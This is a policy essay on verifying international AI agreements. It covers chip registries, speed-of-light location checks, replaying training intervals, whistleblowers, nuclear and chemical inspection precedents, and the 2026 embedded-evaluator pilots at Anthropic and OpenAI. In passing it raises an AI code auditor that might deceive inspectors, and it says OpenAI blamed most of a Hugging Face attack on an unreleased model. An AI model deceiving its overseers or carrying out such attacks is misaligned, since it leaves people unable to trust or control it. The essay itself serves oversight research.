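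Sales records have a similar problem of scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. The 30,000 chips in the example are less than 1% of that total, so a government could account for 99% of one year's chips and still miss enough of them for the run.

### Methods and their readiness

Inspectors would therefore need evidence from inside the data centres or from the people who work there. The table's ratings for hardware and inspections follow Ansari, and those for people and intelligence follow *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

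| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and whether any are missing | Needs engineering but no new science | How much computing power each owner has, and where |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Same, for versions that need only software | The chip's approximate position |
| On-chip records | Which model, code and data a chip used | Needs research | Very little if the chip is secure; possibly everything if it is not |
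| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Ready now | The site's layout and security |
| Confirmation of declared work | That a training run happened as the developer described it | Needs research | Little more than a pass or fail, if it works |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible violations of any kind | Ready now, but of uncertain reliability | Whatever the person knows |
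| National intelligence | Possible violations of any kind | In use | Whatever secrets the spies obtain |

**Registries and location checks.** A registry gives every advanced chip an identity and tracks it from manufacture to disposal. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, which is a precedent for sharing the locations of data centres, though governments might object to publishing them.

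A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection. Ansari cites researchers who estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

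Chips could also keep a signed record of their own work. Some recent chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which should let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. An inspector could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

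It is hard to secure against a government that owns the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Designers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari adds that current versions do not work across many AI chips at once, and a frontier training run needs thousands. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one country would also have to rely on chips from the other's companies.

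Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare them with a registry, but they cannot see what the chips did last month or be at every site. According to a study that Ansari cites, the most demanding form of AI audit, with visits at short notice and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

The most promising way to confirm that a training run matches what the developer declared, without taking the model, is to repeat small parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals at random, and a separate computer repeats the training for those intervals to check that the results roughly match the saved copies. The inspecting government would supply and secure that computer's chips, and the developer would control every connection out of the room, so that almost nothing could leave except the result of the comparison.

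If the developer has misdescribed a share f of the intervals and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^n

An inspector who repeats 60 intervals has a 95% chance of catching a developer who misdescribed 5% of the run, but only a 45% chance if the developer misdescribed 1%. If the run had 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 of the chips in the example, which is a manageable amount of computation. But the formula assumes that a false interval always fails the check, and nobody has yet proved that existing methods guarantee this. Repeated training also rarely gives exactly the same result, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to allow.

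Confirming the declared run does not show what else the chips did. Power meters inside the data centre could help to account for their other activity, but they measure electricity rather than operations. If the 30,000 chips had worked at 50% of their peak speed instead of 40%, they could have performed an extra 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the same 96 days, two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meter readings therefore have to be combined with a good model of how efficiently the developer's programs run, or with a second source of evidence, such as devices that sample the traffic between chips.

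**Interviews and whistleblowers.** A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, or asylum for a source's family. Their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. They would probably work better in the United States than in China, where a source might face much harsher punishment, so the US government could reasonably complain that it was more exposed.

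**National intelligence.** Governments can use their own satellites, intercepts and agents without asking permission. American and Russian arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards accepted this openly and forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unwilling to publish the evidence, and other countries may not believe an accusation without it.

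Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least mature. This is mostly right, but physical inspection is an exception. Ansari rates it as ready and includes it in the core of a treaty system. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and intelligence agencies may have more mature methods.

The timetable is a more serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip methods and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Work that started in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can require these methods only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari's pessimistic guess is that this will last until about 2032. For at least the next five years, any agreement would have to rely mainly on registries, power meters, inspectors and other people.

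### Research is harder to observe than computing

Those methods would be even less adequate for the parts of MIRI's draft treaty that restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might check compliance with such restrictions. Scher was also the draft treaty's lead author and so starts from the view that a halt may be necessary, but is frank about the difficulties.

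The main difficulty is that new techniques can be developed with little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new techniques in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about as much power as an electric car on a home charger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Monitoring computing power would therefore slow research without revealing all of it.

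Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for supervising organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how people use declared chips, and three for stopping the spread of algorithms and of AI systems that can do research. Five of the 28, such as having national leaders insist on compliance, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher is also doubtful about some of the others, such as polygraph tests. The CIA requires its staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they screen people reliably.

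Confidentiality is harder to protect when inspecting research than when inspecting computing. An inspector can count chips without learning what they are for, but can hardly tell whether a project is forbidden research without learning what it is about. One of Scher's proposals is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the system had read all the code, understood it and not deceived them, so much of the original problem would remain.

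AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. That would make secret work harder to find, since a developer can copy an AI system far more easily than it can recruit a scientist. But monitoring software closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A 90% cut might satisfy a government that wanted more time to prepare, but it would not satisfy one that feared a single secret breakthrough. The paper also leaves open which research to forbid, and inspectors would have no clear rule to apply until that is decided.

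### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have in their favour

IAEA inspectors look for a material, which gives them an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. They compare a plant's records of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements. Cameras, samples from the surroundings and satellite images help them find anything missing from the records. Nuclear material is radioactive and takes large, expensive plants to produce. An inspector can weigh it without learning how to build a warhead. In nuclear arms control, the host's staff also accompany the inspectors throughout.

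Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that they are expensive, countable and made in a few factories. But they give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and the dangerous product is a file that anyone with access can copy. Confirming that no chips are missing is less informative than confirming that no uranium is missing, as the IAEA does, because an inspector would still not know what the chips had been used to make.

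The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the better comparison, because it covers private companies with trade secrets. It sorts chemicals by risk, and inspectors visit factories and can interview staff. During a visit to a suspected site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. This compromise works in a chemical plant because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. In an AI data centre the evidence is on the computers, so logging them off to protect secrets would also prevent inspectors from checking the evidence.

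The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this power since the convention took effect in 1997. Perhaps the threat alone has discouraged cheating, or perhaps governments have found such an accusation too damaging to make. Either way, negotiators could not assume that a similar right in an AI treaty would lead to inspections.

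Both systems also had time to develop. Governments built nuclear verification over decades, starting with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the properties of uranium did not change in that time. AI inspectors would have to keep revising what they looked for as training became more efficient.

### The first outsiders inside the companies

The nearest thing to a working trial began at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the evaluator METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according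 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Their first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration.

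Readers cannot check this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the missing material to a British parliamentary committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

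The access was still useful, because the public report alone would have given an outsider a different impression. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could read the private version, which was less certain, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

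Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But the August figures suggest that METR can correct what a company tells the public, even if it cannot make the company do anything.

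OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The case for letting assessors in before a model is finished is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

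OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms also differ from one assessor to the next:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules appear in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
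- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
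- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these limits. OpenAI blamed an unreleased model for most of the Hugging Face attack, and under Transluce's terms the public would learn nothing from its tests of such a model. Transluce and Apollo are allowed to explain how the restrictions affected their work, so readers can distinguish a test that found no problems from one that was incomplete. Most company reports don't make that possible.

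### Why rival governments are a different matter

Anthropic and OpenAI invited people they already knew, from organisations they had worked with before, and kept the right to decide what information could leave the company. A government that accepted inspectors from a rival would have none of these protections.

Redacting a report hides secrets from its readers but not from the people who wrote it. METR's staff have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, and Anthropic trusts them not to pass it on. A Chinese official who had seen the same evidence could describe it to colleagues in Beijing, even if the published version left it out. Sending METR instead would not help much, because the Chinese government has little reason to believe an American non-profit's account of an American company, especially with most of the evidence missing.

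The assessors also study only what the companies show them. Nobody has asked them to establish that OpenAI has no undeclared data centre or that the American armed forces are not training their own model, and no company could give them permission to find out. Companies also have different motives from governments for accepting inspection. A company may gain customers or avoid stricter laws by letting evaluators in, even if its competitors do not, whereas a government benefits mainly from its rival accepting inspection as well.

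The trials show that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory and publish something useful, at least for a few weeks. Under domestic law, a regulator could require similar access and set the redaction rules itself. Between rivals, current methods could support an agreement on how many chips each side has and roughly how much they are used, but not yet one on what each side's models can do.

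The guarded computer that repeats parts of a training run might eventually make that possible. Governments could test it by having American and Chinese engineers build a small one together and use it to check the training of an older model whose weights, code and data its developer had already published. If either side found a way to cheat or steal information, no secrets would be lost.
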